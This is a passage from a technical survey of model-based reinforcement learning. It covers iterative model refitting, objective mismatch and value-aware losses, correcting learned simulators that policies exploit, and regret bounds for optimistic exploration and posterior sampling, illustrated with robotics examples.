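The iterative method beat the batch method with all three exploration distributions and always performed well eventually. In each version of the hovering task, the batch method did well with only one of the three, so a developer would have had to guess the right one in advance. The iterative method also eventually beat the expert controller. The expert's commands came from a linear approximation of the helicopter that was accurate close to the hovering position, but noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that position. The iterative method fitted its linear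 model to the states the helicopter actually reached.

Abbeel and Ng's method, which used the expert only in the first round, improved at first and then reached a plateau. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of exploration data after that round. After 100 rounds of equal size, the expert's share of the data falls to 1%, the same share that raised the error term to 9 in the example above. Training can then favor a model that is wrong about the expert's flights if it is more accurate about the flights of its own policies.

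In the funnel task, each method collected 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds. The controller from the initial model could not perform the manoeuvre at all. The iterative method learned it with all three exploration distributions, while Abbeel and Ng's method improved only slightly.

In the hovering task, Ross and Bagnell stopped a training run early if the state and controls strayed too far from hovering, because the helicopter would have had to recover from such an event. Test runs always lasted the full 20 seconds. Stopping early left little data from the most distant states, although the theorem assumes samples from everywhere the policy goes. It is also easier to stop a run in simulation than in reality, where someone would have to rescue the helicopter.

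### Optimizing only where there are data

Vemula and colleagues kept the half-and-half data collection and changed the optimization. Their algorithm, LAMPS, improves the policy only at states drawn from the exploration distribution, rather than searching for the best policy in the whole model. This takes much less computation and gives the optimizer less opportunity to exploit errors elsewhere in the model.

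In a rerun of the helicopter task, LAMPS learned a better policy than Ross and Bagnell's algorithm from the same amount of real data. It also needed far fewer calls to the optimizer's most compute-intensive routine.

In tests on simulated walking robots, a standard model-based algorithm, MBPO, started from 10,000 random samples and then learned from its own policy's data. A version that also drew on an exploration dataset in every round needed fewer real steps to reach the same performance, and LAMPS needed fewer still. LAMPS also had a large advantage in a maze where reward was rare and the exploration data included only a few expert runs.

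However, LAMPS depends more heavily on good exploration data. In its bound, the comparison policy's mismatch factor multiplies the optimization error as well as the model error. If the exploration distribution misses states a good policy would visit, LAMPS barely optimizes in those states.

### Choosing the exploration data

Expert demonstrations keep the mismatch factor low for the expert's policy, but they contain few mistakes. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026), which proposes training robot policies inside a world model, combines random actions with demonstrations by expert and semi-expert policies because either source alone might leave parts of the environment unexplored.

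Which data is best also depends on the goal. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) analyses learners that start with a fixed dataset and then collect more data. The dataset should cover what the best policy does if the goal is to end with a good policy, but covering other policies can help if the goal is to keep losses low during learning. One explanation is that recordings of a bad policy let the learner reject it without trying it.

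Poor exploration data need not ruin a method, although Ross and Bagnell's error term grows without limit as the data cover less of what a good policy does. For a simpler kind of decision problem, *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) gives guarantees that match those of a learner with no prior data when the dataset is bad. Such a learner has to explore for itself, for example by planning optimistically.

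### The mixture in recent world models

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, apply the same idea to robot policies that work from camera images. Their system, SAILOR, starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations, then searches in a learned world model for corrections to the policy's plans. They train the world model on a mixture of expert data and the system's own runs, citing Ross and Bagnell.

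SAILOR beat the imitation policy on all 12 of its simulated tasks. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues removed the expert data from the world model's updates. This reduced early performance in a task where the robot pokes a cube, and final performance in one where it moves a cereal box. They also found it useful to use about 20% of the allowed trials to run the initial policy before any search began, so that the world model was already accurate where the search would start.

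The SAILOR paper also tested whether more search would expose errors in the learned components. SAILOR normally compares 256 candidate plans at each search step during training. When it compared eight times as many, its real success rate did not fall. If the search had been exploiting the world model or the learned reward, more search would probably have lowered that rate.

*WorldSample* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a video model of a real robot. It compares a version tuned on demonstrations with one tuned on demonstrations plus the policy's own runs. Given the actions from real runs held out of training, the second version generated images much closer to the real ones. This comparison measures image quality, so it doesn't show how much better a policy trained in the model would be.

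Collecting data where the plan goes does not always work. Agrawal and colleagues ran their gradient-based planner's action sequences in a conventional simulator, which stood in for the real world, and retrained the model on the results. The success rate stayed at 76% in a block-pushing task and at 80% in a task that required steering around a wall. It rose from 68% to 88% in a maze, but even there the gap between predicted and true results did not shrink.

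This outcome is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which guarantees a good policy only if the refitted models become accurate on the planner's own data. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the model's erratic response to small changes in the actions, rather than missing data, is the cause. A model can respond this way even when it predicts next states well, and a planner that follows the gradient relies on these responses. Retraining on the planner's runs left the model as erratic as before.

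*Adversarial training* worked better. It slightly alters recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome. This made the model's responses smoother and narrowed the gap. Without any new runs, success rose to 92% in block pushing, 96% in the wall task and 98% in the maze.

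## Refitting the model for decisions and not only for accuracy

Ross and Bagnell's loop determines which recordings enter each refit. The refit then maximizes the probability, or *likelihood*, that the model gives to the recorded next states, counting every recorded step equally. But the optimizer uses that model to find the plan with the highest return. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the difference between these two goals *objective mismatch* in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

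The mismatch matters because limited capacity, data and training time leave some errors after every refit. Training with a loss that counts all errors equally may remove ten errors that don't affect a plan and leave one that ruins it.

### A misplaced cliff edge

Suppose a robot has to cross a rooftop that its model divides into 100 cells. It loses 1 point for each step, gains 50 for reaching the far side, and loses 100 for falling off, which ends the run. The direct route takes 10 steps, but the fifth goes over the edge at a notch in the roof. A detour around the notch takes 14 steps.

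Model A puts the edge in the right place but is wrong about 10 other cells, where it predicts that the robot will slip and need an extra step. Three of those cells lie on the detour. Model B is right about every cell except the notch, which it treats as solid roof.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells predicted wrongly | 10 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Predicted return of the direct route | −105 | 40 |
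| Predicted return of the detour | 33 | 36 |
| Chosen plan | Detour | Direct route |
| Real return of the chosen plan | 36 | −105 |

Model B makes a tenth as many errors as the other model, but the plan made with it sends the robot off the roof. A learner that must choose between these two models, and counts errors in every cell equally, will choose B.

### How closely accuracy tracks reward

Lambert and colleagues measured the mismatch in two simulated tasks. In cart-pole, a cart has to balance a pole, and in half cheetah, a two-legged robot has to run. They collected 1,000 trained models for cart-pole and 2,400 for half cheetah, planned with each one, and averaged its reward over 10 trials. They then correlated each model's average reward with its likelihood on three kinds of data.

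| Data used to measure likelihood | Correlation in cart-pole | Correlation in half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs of the learned policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Broad sample of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.59, leaves about two thirds of the variation in reward unexplained. In cart-pole, accuracy over the whole range of states barely predicts reward. The cart-pole reward also peaked during training and then declined while the error on held-out data was still slowly falling, so a developer who stopped at the lowest error would have kept a model that earned less reward than an earlier one.

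The team also used a search algorithm to alter a cart-pole model that had earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. The search adjusted the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood fell. The reward dropped to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. So a model can differ only slightly from a good one and look just as accurate, yet lead to much worse control. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, since this search was designed to find one.

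One improvement that takes little extra work is to measure likelihood on whole stretches of a run instead of on shuffled single steps. Lambert and colleagues found that this somewhat raised the correlation between likelihood and reward in both tasks.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, controlled which parts of the state the model's errors affected. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it carries the key. The rest are irrelevant, such as the position of a wandering distractor. With two models whose total errors differed by 1%, the agent succeeded in 97% and 37% of runs, because the second model's noise fell mostly on the relevant numbers. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and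 −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers. Most of those models had artificial noise, though, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven that had learned from data.

Another learned model in that study failed in a way that averages would not reveal. It had trained on random actions, which almost never pick up the key. At pickup, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", but the door opened in the model only above 0.5. Every simulated path through the door therefore failed, and the agent never reached the goal.

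*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that scoring video models by image quality repeats the same mistake. Still, training for accuracy helps. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a game-playing agent chose actions by predicting each one's result and estimating that result's value. It succeeded in 61.7% of games with an untrained predictor and 70.4% when it was given the true results. Training the predictor on next observations raised success to 66.4%, closing about half the gap.

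### Reweighting the data

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys 46 papers that try to remove the mismatch. The simplest remedies keep the prediction loss but change how much each recording counts toward it.

Lambert and colleagues gave each cart-pole sample a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from an expert's path. The weighting improved the reward with small training sets, but results became more erratic with larger ones. They also found that training only on samples very close to the path made control worse, because small disturbances pushed the cart into states the model had not been trained on. The bigger obstacle is that the method needs the best path in advance, which the planner is supposed to find.

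Reward is a poor substitute, even though it comes with every recording. Reward is usually highest near the target, so weighting by it would make the model accurate there but give too little weight to the route that leads to the target.

Several methods in the survey weight recordings by how relevant they are to the current policy. One was motivated by the observation that a model trained evenly on all data does worse on the newest data than overall. The ideal weight is the ratio of how often the current policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the data, like the ratios in Ross and Bagnell's mismatch factor. A learned estimator has to supply this ratio, and one trained on earlier policies may be wrong about the next. The weights can also become extreme. In the empty-hand example, the weight would be 1,000, so one faulty recording would count as much as a thousand ordinary ones.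 If the data contain no recordings of an empty hand, reweighting can't help, and someone has to run the robot to collect them.

It also matters what the weights apply to. Wang and colleagues trained models on 20,000 steps with different weightings:

| Weighting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All errors equal | 75% |
| Extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 79% |
| Extra weight on the six relevant numbers | 35% |
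| Irrelevant numbers left out of the loss | 4% |

Weighting events gives a gain within the noise, but weighting the relevant numbers causes losses larger than the noise. A model that ignores the distractor predicts nonsense values for it, feeds them into its next prediction and soon drifts away from anything in its training data. Wang and colleagues knew which numbers were relevant because they had designed the grid, and their attempt to estimate relevance from data failed.

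*Model What Matters* (2026) applies both ideas to agents built on language models. It selects which parts of an observation to predict, weights each one, and adds the prediction loss to ordinary reward training.

### Scoring predictions by their value

A *value-aware* loss ignores how far the predicted state is from the real one and compares what the two are worth:

loss = [V(predicted next state) − V(real next state)]²

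Here V is the robot's expected return from a given state onward. On the rooftop, each of model A's ten errors puts the value off by one step, for a total loss of 10. Model B predicts that the robot reaches a state five steps from the goal, worth 45, when it actually falls, for −100, so its loss is 145², or 21,025. The learner now selects A because its loss is far lower, and nobody has to mark the notch as important.

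The weakness is that nobody knows V. Suppose the robot has never fallen, and its value network assigns the ground below the roof the same value, 45, as the cells around the notch. Model B's loss is then zero, so the loss doesn't detect the error that matters most.

The first value-aware loss dealt with this by guarding against the worst possible value function, which made it hard to optimize. Later versions, including the loss in MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, use the latest estimate of the value function instead. One version has a proven limit on regret when the planner is optimistic. Wei and colleagues describe follow-up work in which the loss worked poorly when the model predicted states far from the data, where value estimates are unreliable, and could explode early in training. A variant that kept predictions close to the recorded states avoided these problems.

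Another fault remains even when V is correct. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that losses of this family can favor the wrong model if the model's predictions are random. Suppose a grip holds half the time, and the result is worth 100 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is 50. Training compares one random prediction with one real outcome. Leaving out a term that is the same for every model, the expected loss is

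(error in the average value)² + variance of the model's own predictions.

The true model predicts the average value without error, but its variance is 2,500. A model that always predicts a state worth 70 has no variance and an error of 20, so its loss is 400. The learner would choose this second model even though it overrates the grip.

Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two predictions from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. The correction doesn't extend to training the value function with the same loss, as MuZero does, so they recommend a standard loss for the value function.

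### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy to maximize the same quantity. The policy runs in the model, and each simulated step earns

(1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) + a constant,

where r is the ordinary reward, p is the probability of that transition in reality and q is its probability in the model. A transition that the model makes 100 times too likely costs log 100, or about 4.6. They prove that the discounted sum of these rewards, on average, never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's real expected return. Raising it therefore raises a floor under real performance.

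The ratio p/q can't be computed directly because p is unknown. Instead, a second network learns to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, and its output gives an estimate of the ratio. The proof holds only if this classifier is optimal. If its training data includes no real examples of a hand closing on air, it may well classify a simulated transition in which the box teleports as real.

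In a grid test, Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to treat all nine cells in each block alike, which blurred the obstacles. The policy with the classifier term avoided the blurred areas and reached the goal, while a policy without it tried to go through a wall. In the simulated robot tasks, however, the classifier term discouraged exploration and lowered performance, so they dropped it from the policy's reward, which meant the guarantee no longer held. This practical version roughly matched MBPO on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. On a screw-turning task, it also beat a value-aware loss and a value-weighted likelihood, both of which did poorly.

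The shared objective makes the model optimistic because it trains the model, as well as the policy, to increase returns. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would move toward the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this optimism may help a policy discover the task, but the puck error is almost the same as the invisible force that the G1's repair removed. In the full objective, the classifier term is meant to keep the policy from relying on such errors, but the practical version omits this term from the policy's reward.

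### Training through the planner

The most direct remedy is to treat the planner as part of the network. Each training step runs the planner on the current model, measures the result on real data, and computes how a small change in each model parameter would have changed that result. In the rooftop example, only a correction to the notch would improve model B's plan, so training would concentrate there.

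This only works if the plan changes smoothly as the model changes. An ordinary planner switches abruptly from one route to another, and between switches a small change in the model has no effect on the plan, so developers have to use a softened version of the planner's choice. The computation also runs through the whole planning process, which has kept most applications small. Wei and colleagues report that one such method beat likelihood training in cart-pole and one simulated robot task when the network was very small or the state included irrelevant numbers. Both conditions make it harder for a model to fit everything.

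### What these losses mean for patching exploits

Two quite different models can lead to the same best policy, so a model trained only for decisions need not match the recordings. That weakens the comparison step of the loop. If the simulated box and the real one diverge at the fifth timestep, the difference may be an exploit or a harmless inaccuracy.

Wei and colleagues warn that errors in a model fitted for decisions may offset one another. Patching the model to match reality in only some states can therefore make its values worse.

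A model fitted for decisions also becomes tied to its task. In a second task on Wang and colleagues' grid, the color of a marker decided which of two goals was safe. A model with noise in the color succeeded 97% of the time on the first task, where color was irrelevant, but only 82% on the second. As developers add more tasks and policies whose values a model must get right, the set of acceptable models shrinks toward the true one. Developers often compromise by keeping a prediction loss alongside the value terms. For a simulator they intend to repair over many rounds, ordinary prediction with extra weight on critical events seems safer, because they can still see its errors.

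### Fine-tuning, retraining and the weight of new data

Retraining a large simulator from scratch in every round usually takes too much compute, and continuing from the previous round's version carries over any damage. Amigo and colleagues used a compromise, restarting each round from the pretrained model and training it on all the data collected so far.

New exploit data can be a tiny part of such a refit. The first round added 0.19 hours of play to the existing 16.5, so the new data made up 1.1% of the total. If the refit sampled all recordings evenly, the new exploit would have appeared in only about 34 updates' worth of data out of 3,000. On the rooftop, the notch would need a weight of more than 10 for model A to score better on an ordinary loss.

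Giving new recordings too much weight causes a different error. Suppose the hand hides the box from the camera, and the old data contain 1,000 lifting poses with a box in the hand. A policy that exploits the model adds 50 with an empty hand. If those counts reflect how often each case occurs, a model that can't distinguish the two should predict an empty hand about 5% of the time. If each new recording counts 20 times, the model will predict an empty hand half the time, even for a good lift. The weight matters much less when the model's inputs show whether the hand is empty, because the model can then fit both cases. Developers should therefore check whether the recordings give the model enough information to recognize an exploit before raising its weight.

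### Keeping earlier repairs

A network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In a simulator, this could bring back an old exploit. Most of the recent evidence comes from policies rather than simulators. *RECALL* (2026) fine-tuned robot policies on recordings of recoveries from failure. Success on tasks the robot could already do fell sharply when the policies trained on the new recordings alone, but stayed at 95.6% when the old data was mixed in.

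Some results are more encouraging. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that language models forget less under reinforcement learning than when they copy given answers, mainly because they train on their own outputs. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot policies learned one task after another by reinforcement learning. That result depended on combining training on the policy's own data with a large pretrained model and updates to only a small set of added weights.

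Simulator developers can apply the last two conditions, as Luo and colleagues did when they refitted a small set of added weights. The first doesn't carry over, because a recording of an exploit shows an outcome to which the simulator assigned low probability. Fitting that recording takes a larger change than training a policy on its own outputs, which are already likely under the policy.

Replaying old data is the most common protection against forgetting. *ARROW* (2026) notes that it often requires storing millions of samples, which strains memory. The G1's 20.9 hours come to about 750,000 images, so storage was a minor concern there. Replay also kept the first repair from fading, since the recordings for that repair still made up 0.9% of the data in the seventh round. *Before We Adapt* (2026) lists two alternatives: penalizing changes to existing parameters and adding new parts to the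 network for new tasks.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, avoid forgetting by refitting a shallow model to all the data so far, which is the follow-the-leader rule from Ross and Bagnell's analysis. This takes little computation when the model is linear in a fixed set of features, because the best fit then depends only on running totals that each new sample updates. On a benchmark that the team had built for the purpose, their agent beat agents with deep world models that used various techniques against forgetting. However, it would be hard to generate camera images like the G1's with a shallow model.

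*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that fitting a model too closely to the current policy's data is often acceptable for a single fixed task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. Forgetting earlier data also matters in a repair loop, because the policy changes in every round and a new policy may return to an old exploit as soon as the simulator allows it again. Developers can catch this early by keeping a few recordings of each past exploit out of the training data and replaying the recorded actions in the simulator after every refit.

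## Guarantees when plans are chosen optimistically

Replaying old exploits in a refitted simulator catches predictions that are too high. Predictions that are too low are harder to catch, because an optimizer avoids the plans they affect. Ross and Bagnell's exploration data can correct them, but someone has to supply data that cover a good policy. An *optimistic* learner doesn't need such data. It keeps every model that fits the data collected so far, picks the most favourable one, and runs the plan that is best under that model.

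### The algorithm

The learner starts with a set of candidate models and repeats four steps:

1. Search all the models in the set and all the policies for the pair with the highest predicted value.
2. Run that policy on the real system.
3. Add the recording to the data.
4. Remove every model that no longer fits the data.

Let M be the model and A the policy that the search picks in some round, and let A* be the policy that is best in reality. As before, M(A) is the policy's value in the model and R(A) is its real value. If the true model is in the set, the search also considered the true model paired with A*, which has a predicted value of R(A*). It picked M and A instead, so M(A) must be at least R(A*). Subtracting R(A) from both sides gives

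R(A*) − R(A) ≤ M(A) − R(A).

The left side is this round's regret, and the right side is its prediction gap. The policy is therefore close to the best one unless the gap is large, in which case the run has produced evidence against M that can be used to correct it.

A loop without optimistic planning has no such guarantee because, in Ross and Bagnell's analysis, its shortfall against the comparison policy also depends on the model's error along that policy's path. Optimism removes that term, so only the model's error along the path the learner runs and records still matters.

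### An example with three models

Suppose a robot can lift a box by its handle, by squeezing its sides or by scooping it up from below. The learner has three candidate models, which predict these returns:

| | Handle | Squeeze | Scoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 30 | 60 |

Model 3 is the true one, and there is no randomness, so a single wrong prediction rules a model out.

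| Round | Models left | Plan, and the model behind it | Predicted | Real | Gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | Squeeze (model 2) | 70 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | Scoop (model 3) | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Scoop (model 3) | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The squeeze earns 30 less than the best plan, which is within the limit of 40 set by the gap. Its result rules out model 2 but doesn't distinguish model 1 from model 3, since both predict 30. The scoop then rules out model 1. Total regret stays at 30 no matter how many rounds follow.

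An ordinary loop that began with model 1 would lift the box by its handle and get the 40 that the model predicted. Its prediction gap would be zero in every round, so it would find nothing to correct, yet it would lose 20 each round compared with scooping. After two rounds, it would have lost more than the optimistic learner ever does.

An optimistic learner incurs regret when the favourable models are wrong. If model 1 were true, the learner would try the squeeze and then the scoop before settling on the handle, for a regret of 10 + 20 = 30. The ordinary loop would have had no regret if it began with model 1. If model 2 were true, the optimistic learner would pick the right plan at once. Its total regret is at most 30, whichever model is true.

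Outcomes vary between runs, so one bad prediction can't rule out a model. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a standard rule for outcomes between 0 and 1. The learner adds up each model's squared prediction errors and keeps every model whose total is within a margin of the lowest total. With probability at least 1 − δ, a margin of 8 log(n/δ), where n is the number of models, keeps the true model in every round.

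For three models and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 33. If the returns in the example are divided by 100, model 2 is off by 0.4 on each squeeze, which adds an average of 0.16 to its squared error compared with the true model. The learner would need about 205 squeezes to drop it. With a million candidate models, the margin would be only about 135, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of models. A learner that compares predictions with recordings at every timestep gets more evidence from each run than one that sees only the return.

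### Adding up the gaps

Total regret is at most the sum of the prediction gaps, so a limit on that sum also limits regret. If trying one plan reveals nothing about the others, the learner has to try each of them separately. Usually, though, plans are related. For example, a run that reveals the box's weight improves the predictions for every way of lifting it.

The *eluder dimension*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how far this sharing goes. It is defined using sequences of decisions in which each one could still surprise a learner who has seen the results of all the earlier ones. For a tolerance ε, a decision could surprise the learner if some model in the class differs from the truth by more than ε on that decision, but its squared differences from the truth on the earlier decisions add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension at ε is the length of the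 longest such sequence for ε or any larger tolerance.

Suppose a model has one unknown number θ between −1 and 1, and predicts that a push of strength x, where x is at most 1, moves the box by θx. With exact measurements, one push reveals θ. If errors up to a tolerance ε are allowed, a wrong model can fit a weak push and still fail on a stronger one. A model whose θ is off by δ fits the earlier pushes within tolerance if δ² times the sum of their squared strengths is at most ε², and it fails on the next push, of strength x, if δx is more than ε. Both can be true only if x² is larger than the sum of the earlier squared strengths.

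That sum therefore more than doubles with each surprise, but no push can be stronger than 1, so the sequence soon ends. The longest sequence has 17 pushes at a tolerance of 0.01 and 30 at a tolerance of 0.0001. A linear model with d unknown numbers allows such a sequence in each of d independent directions, so its eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε).

We can now bound the sum of the gaps. Let β² be the margin for keeping a model. Foster and Rakhlin show that any model still in the set differs from the truth by at most 4β² in total squared error on past decisions. A large gap uses part of this allowance, which limits how often large gaps can occur. Let d now be the eluder dimension. The k-th largest gap is then at most about β√(5d/k). Summing 1/√k over T rounds gives about 2√T, so the gaps total at most about 4.5β√(dT), plus a small term for gaps below the tolerance. Average regret per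 round therefore shrinks as 1/√T.

For a plan with many steps, the analysis also needs a version of the simulation lemma that splits the gap into one-step errors. These errors can be measured along the path the policy takes in reality, where the learner has just collected data.

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, turned this reasoning into a general bound for learned transition models. Leaving out logarithms and constants, expected regret after T time steps is of order

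√(d_K · d_E · T).

Here d_E is the eluder dimension, which determines how often a model that fits the data so far can still predict new data wrongly. The *Kolmogorov dimension*, d_K, determines how many models the learner has to tell apart. It measures how fast the number of models needed to approximate the whole class grows as the permitted error shrinks. If halving the error quadruples that number, the dimension is 2. A class with p parameters usually has a Kolmogorov dimension of about p.

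The bound also contains a factor for how sharply future value changes with the next state. In the rooftop example from the previous section, one cell separates a state worth 45 from a fall worth −100, so this factor would be large.

Bounds like this describe the hardest problem in a class and can be far from typical performance. For a linear model of Ross and Bagnell's helicopter, which has 21 state variables and four controls, both dimensions are around 21 × 25 = 525. The regret bound is then about 525√T, which falls below one unit per step only after about 275,000 steps, whereas their loop learned to hover from 5,000 steps.

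### Sampling one model at random

Osband and Van Roy proved their bound for *posterior sampling*, which avoids the search over all models. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate model, and updates it as data come in. At the start of each run, it draws one model at random from the current probabilities and follows that model's best policy. This requires only an ordinary planner, whereas Osband and Van Roy call their optimistic version computationally intractable even with an approximate planner.

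Posterior sampling works because, given the data, the drawn model and the true model have the same probability distribution. The drawn model's best value therefore equals the best real value on average, though it may be lower in any one round. In the box example, a learner that gives each model a probability of one third sometimes draws model 1, lifts by the handle and learns nothing. If model 3 is true, this learner's expected total regret is 35, compared with 30 for the optimistic learner.

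Osband and Van Roy expect posterior sampling to need less data than optimism in general, because an optimistic learner depends on margins that loose proofs make too wide. However, their guarantee holds only on average over systems drawn from the prior, so it does not cover a particular system that is very unlikely under the prior.

### Keeping models that predict values well

The value-aware losses described earlier can also determine which models stay in the set. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020) use one based on the learner's latest value estimates. These estimates are imperfect and keep changing, but they prove that this can't cause the learner to get stuck.

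Their clearest result concerns models that mix d known transition models in unknown proportions. Over K runs of H steps each, regret is at most of order d√(H³K), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that any algorithm has regret of at least order H√(dK) on some problem of this kind. The bounds differ by a factor of √(dH), or 20 when d is 16 and H is 25, so a better algorithm or a better proof may be possible. Both bounds grow as the square root of the number of runs, so no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case.

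Ayoub and colleagues also tested whether optimism helped. In their RiverSwim task, an agent gets a small reward at the left end of a river and a large one at the right end, but has to swim right against the current. With value-based fitting, the agent had much lower regret when it planned optimistically than when it occasionally took random actions. Value-based fitting did worse than ordinary next-state fitting when both relied on random actions. MuZero plays Go and chess very well without optimism, so some tasks evidently don't need it.

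### Continuous control

Robots have continuous states and actions, and the set of consistent models is infinite. *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) handles this with an algorithm called LC3. It assumes that the next state is a weighted sum of known features of the current state and action, plus random noise. Only the weights are unknown, and the learner fits them by least squares. The consistent models form an ellipsoid around the fit, narrower in directions with more data.

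Regret again grows as the square root of the number of runs. The bound uses the *information gain* instead of the eluder dimension. The information gain measures how much the recordings could reveal about the unknown weights, and it can stay small even when there are infinitely many features.

Finding the best policy and model in the ellipsoid is NP-hard in general. Kakade and colleagues assume a planner that can do this, but used a form of posterior sampling in their experiments. In a small maze, the learner first reached the goal after 25 runs on average. Random actions and PETS, a method that models uncertainty but doesn't direct exploration toward it, did not reach the goal within 50 runs.

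Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, found a way to run the optimistic search with an ordinary planner. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, starts from a model that gives a best guess and error bars for each number in the next state. It then adds an imaginary control for each of those numbers:

next state = best guess + β × (error bar) × η.

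The planner can set η anywhere between −1 and 1, so it can move the predicted state to any point within the (scaled) error bars. In effect, it can assume any favorable outcome that the data haven't yet ruled out. It chooses real and imaginary controls together, but the robot carries out only the real ones.

Curi and colleagues tested this on a pendulum task that gives reward only near the upright position and penalizes each action. Without the penalty, all the methods learned to swing the pendulum up. At the highest penalty, only H-UCRL did, while an ordinary planner and posterior sampling left it hanging. All the methods did equally well in reaching and pushing tasks where reward rose steadily toward the goal, which suggests that optimism matters most when early attempts are penalized and earn no reward.

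The imaginary controls also make planning harder. For a simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 numbers in its state, the planner would have to choose 88 controls. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by planning with the model's best guess alone and adding a bonus to the reward wherever the model is uncertain. This is the pessimistic penalty with its sign reversed. If the bonus is large enough, a policy's score is at least its real value, so the argument for optimism still applies. Its proven regret bound grows somewhat faster with the information gain than LC3's. In practice, developers tune the size of the bonus automatically or by trial and error.

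In tests on two small tasks, H-UCRL took about three times as much computing time as the bonus method and did somewhat worse. Sukhija and colleagues suspect this is because its planning problem is harder. They also taught a real radio-controlled car to park by drifting, with reward only near the goal. The car learned in 20 trials with the bonus. Without it, the same method succeeded in one of five attempts, and in the other four the car ended up not moving. But the bonus made little difference on most of their camera-based simulated tasks.

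### When the true model is missing

All these guarantees assume that the problem is realizable, or very nearly so. If the learner in the box example had only models 1 and 2, it would try the squeeze, drop model 2 and lift by the handle from then on. Model 1 predicts the handle's return perfectly, so nothing would reveal that scooping is better.

Ross and Bagnell's theorem doesn't assume this, but it needs suitable exploration data. Neither condition is certain to hold for a robot simulator, where every model is somewhat wrong. Ayoub and colleagues note that a wider margin can extend their bound to models that are slightly wrong, but they leave the details to later work.

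H-UCRL's version of the condition requires the real next state, apart from noise, to always lie within the model's scaled error bars. Neural networks don't automatically meet this condition. If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, the error bars are narrow despite the mistake, so they don't lead the planner to explore further.

The choice of features can also violate the condition. LC3 with general-purpose random features did well on simple control tasks but scored −1,017 on a hopping robot, where PETS scored 1,125. In another test, a simulated arm and hand had to pick up a ball with unknown physical properties. LC3 made no progress with random features but succeeded within 10 attempts when Kakade and colleagues used the predictions of six physics simulators as features.

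### When the planner falls short

The central inequality assumes that the search finds the best pair of model and policy. If the search can miss the best value by 5, a round's regret can be 5 more than its prediction gap. A plan can achieve exactly its predicted value and still be 5 worse than the best in every round, however much data is collected.

Practical versions rely on approximations. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes a simple way to run H-UCRL. At each simulated step, the program draws several next states at random within the error bars and continues from the one with the highest reward. This is fast, but it can miss a state that leads to high reward only later.

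H-UCRL's guarantee also weakens as plans get longer, because its general bound contains a factor raised to the power of the number of steps. If that factor is 2, a 50-step plan multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁵. LC3's bound grows only polynomially with the number of steps, but it requires the planner that nobody knows how to build in general.

### When the eluder dimension is too large

For a neural network, the eluder dimension can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves this for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and then increases linearly. With d inputs, the eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R limits the size of the neuron's weights and ε is the tolerance. For R = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 10, this lower bound is about 9.8 million.

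This is because such a neuron can be zero everywhere except in one small region. Each test then checks a single region, and the number of separate regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The same could happen with a simulator that is right everywhere except in a few unrelated spots. A large eluder dimension makes the guarantee useless, but it doesn't prove that learning will be slow. Foster and Rakhlin describe another algorithm that does better on this class.

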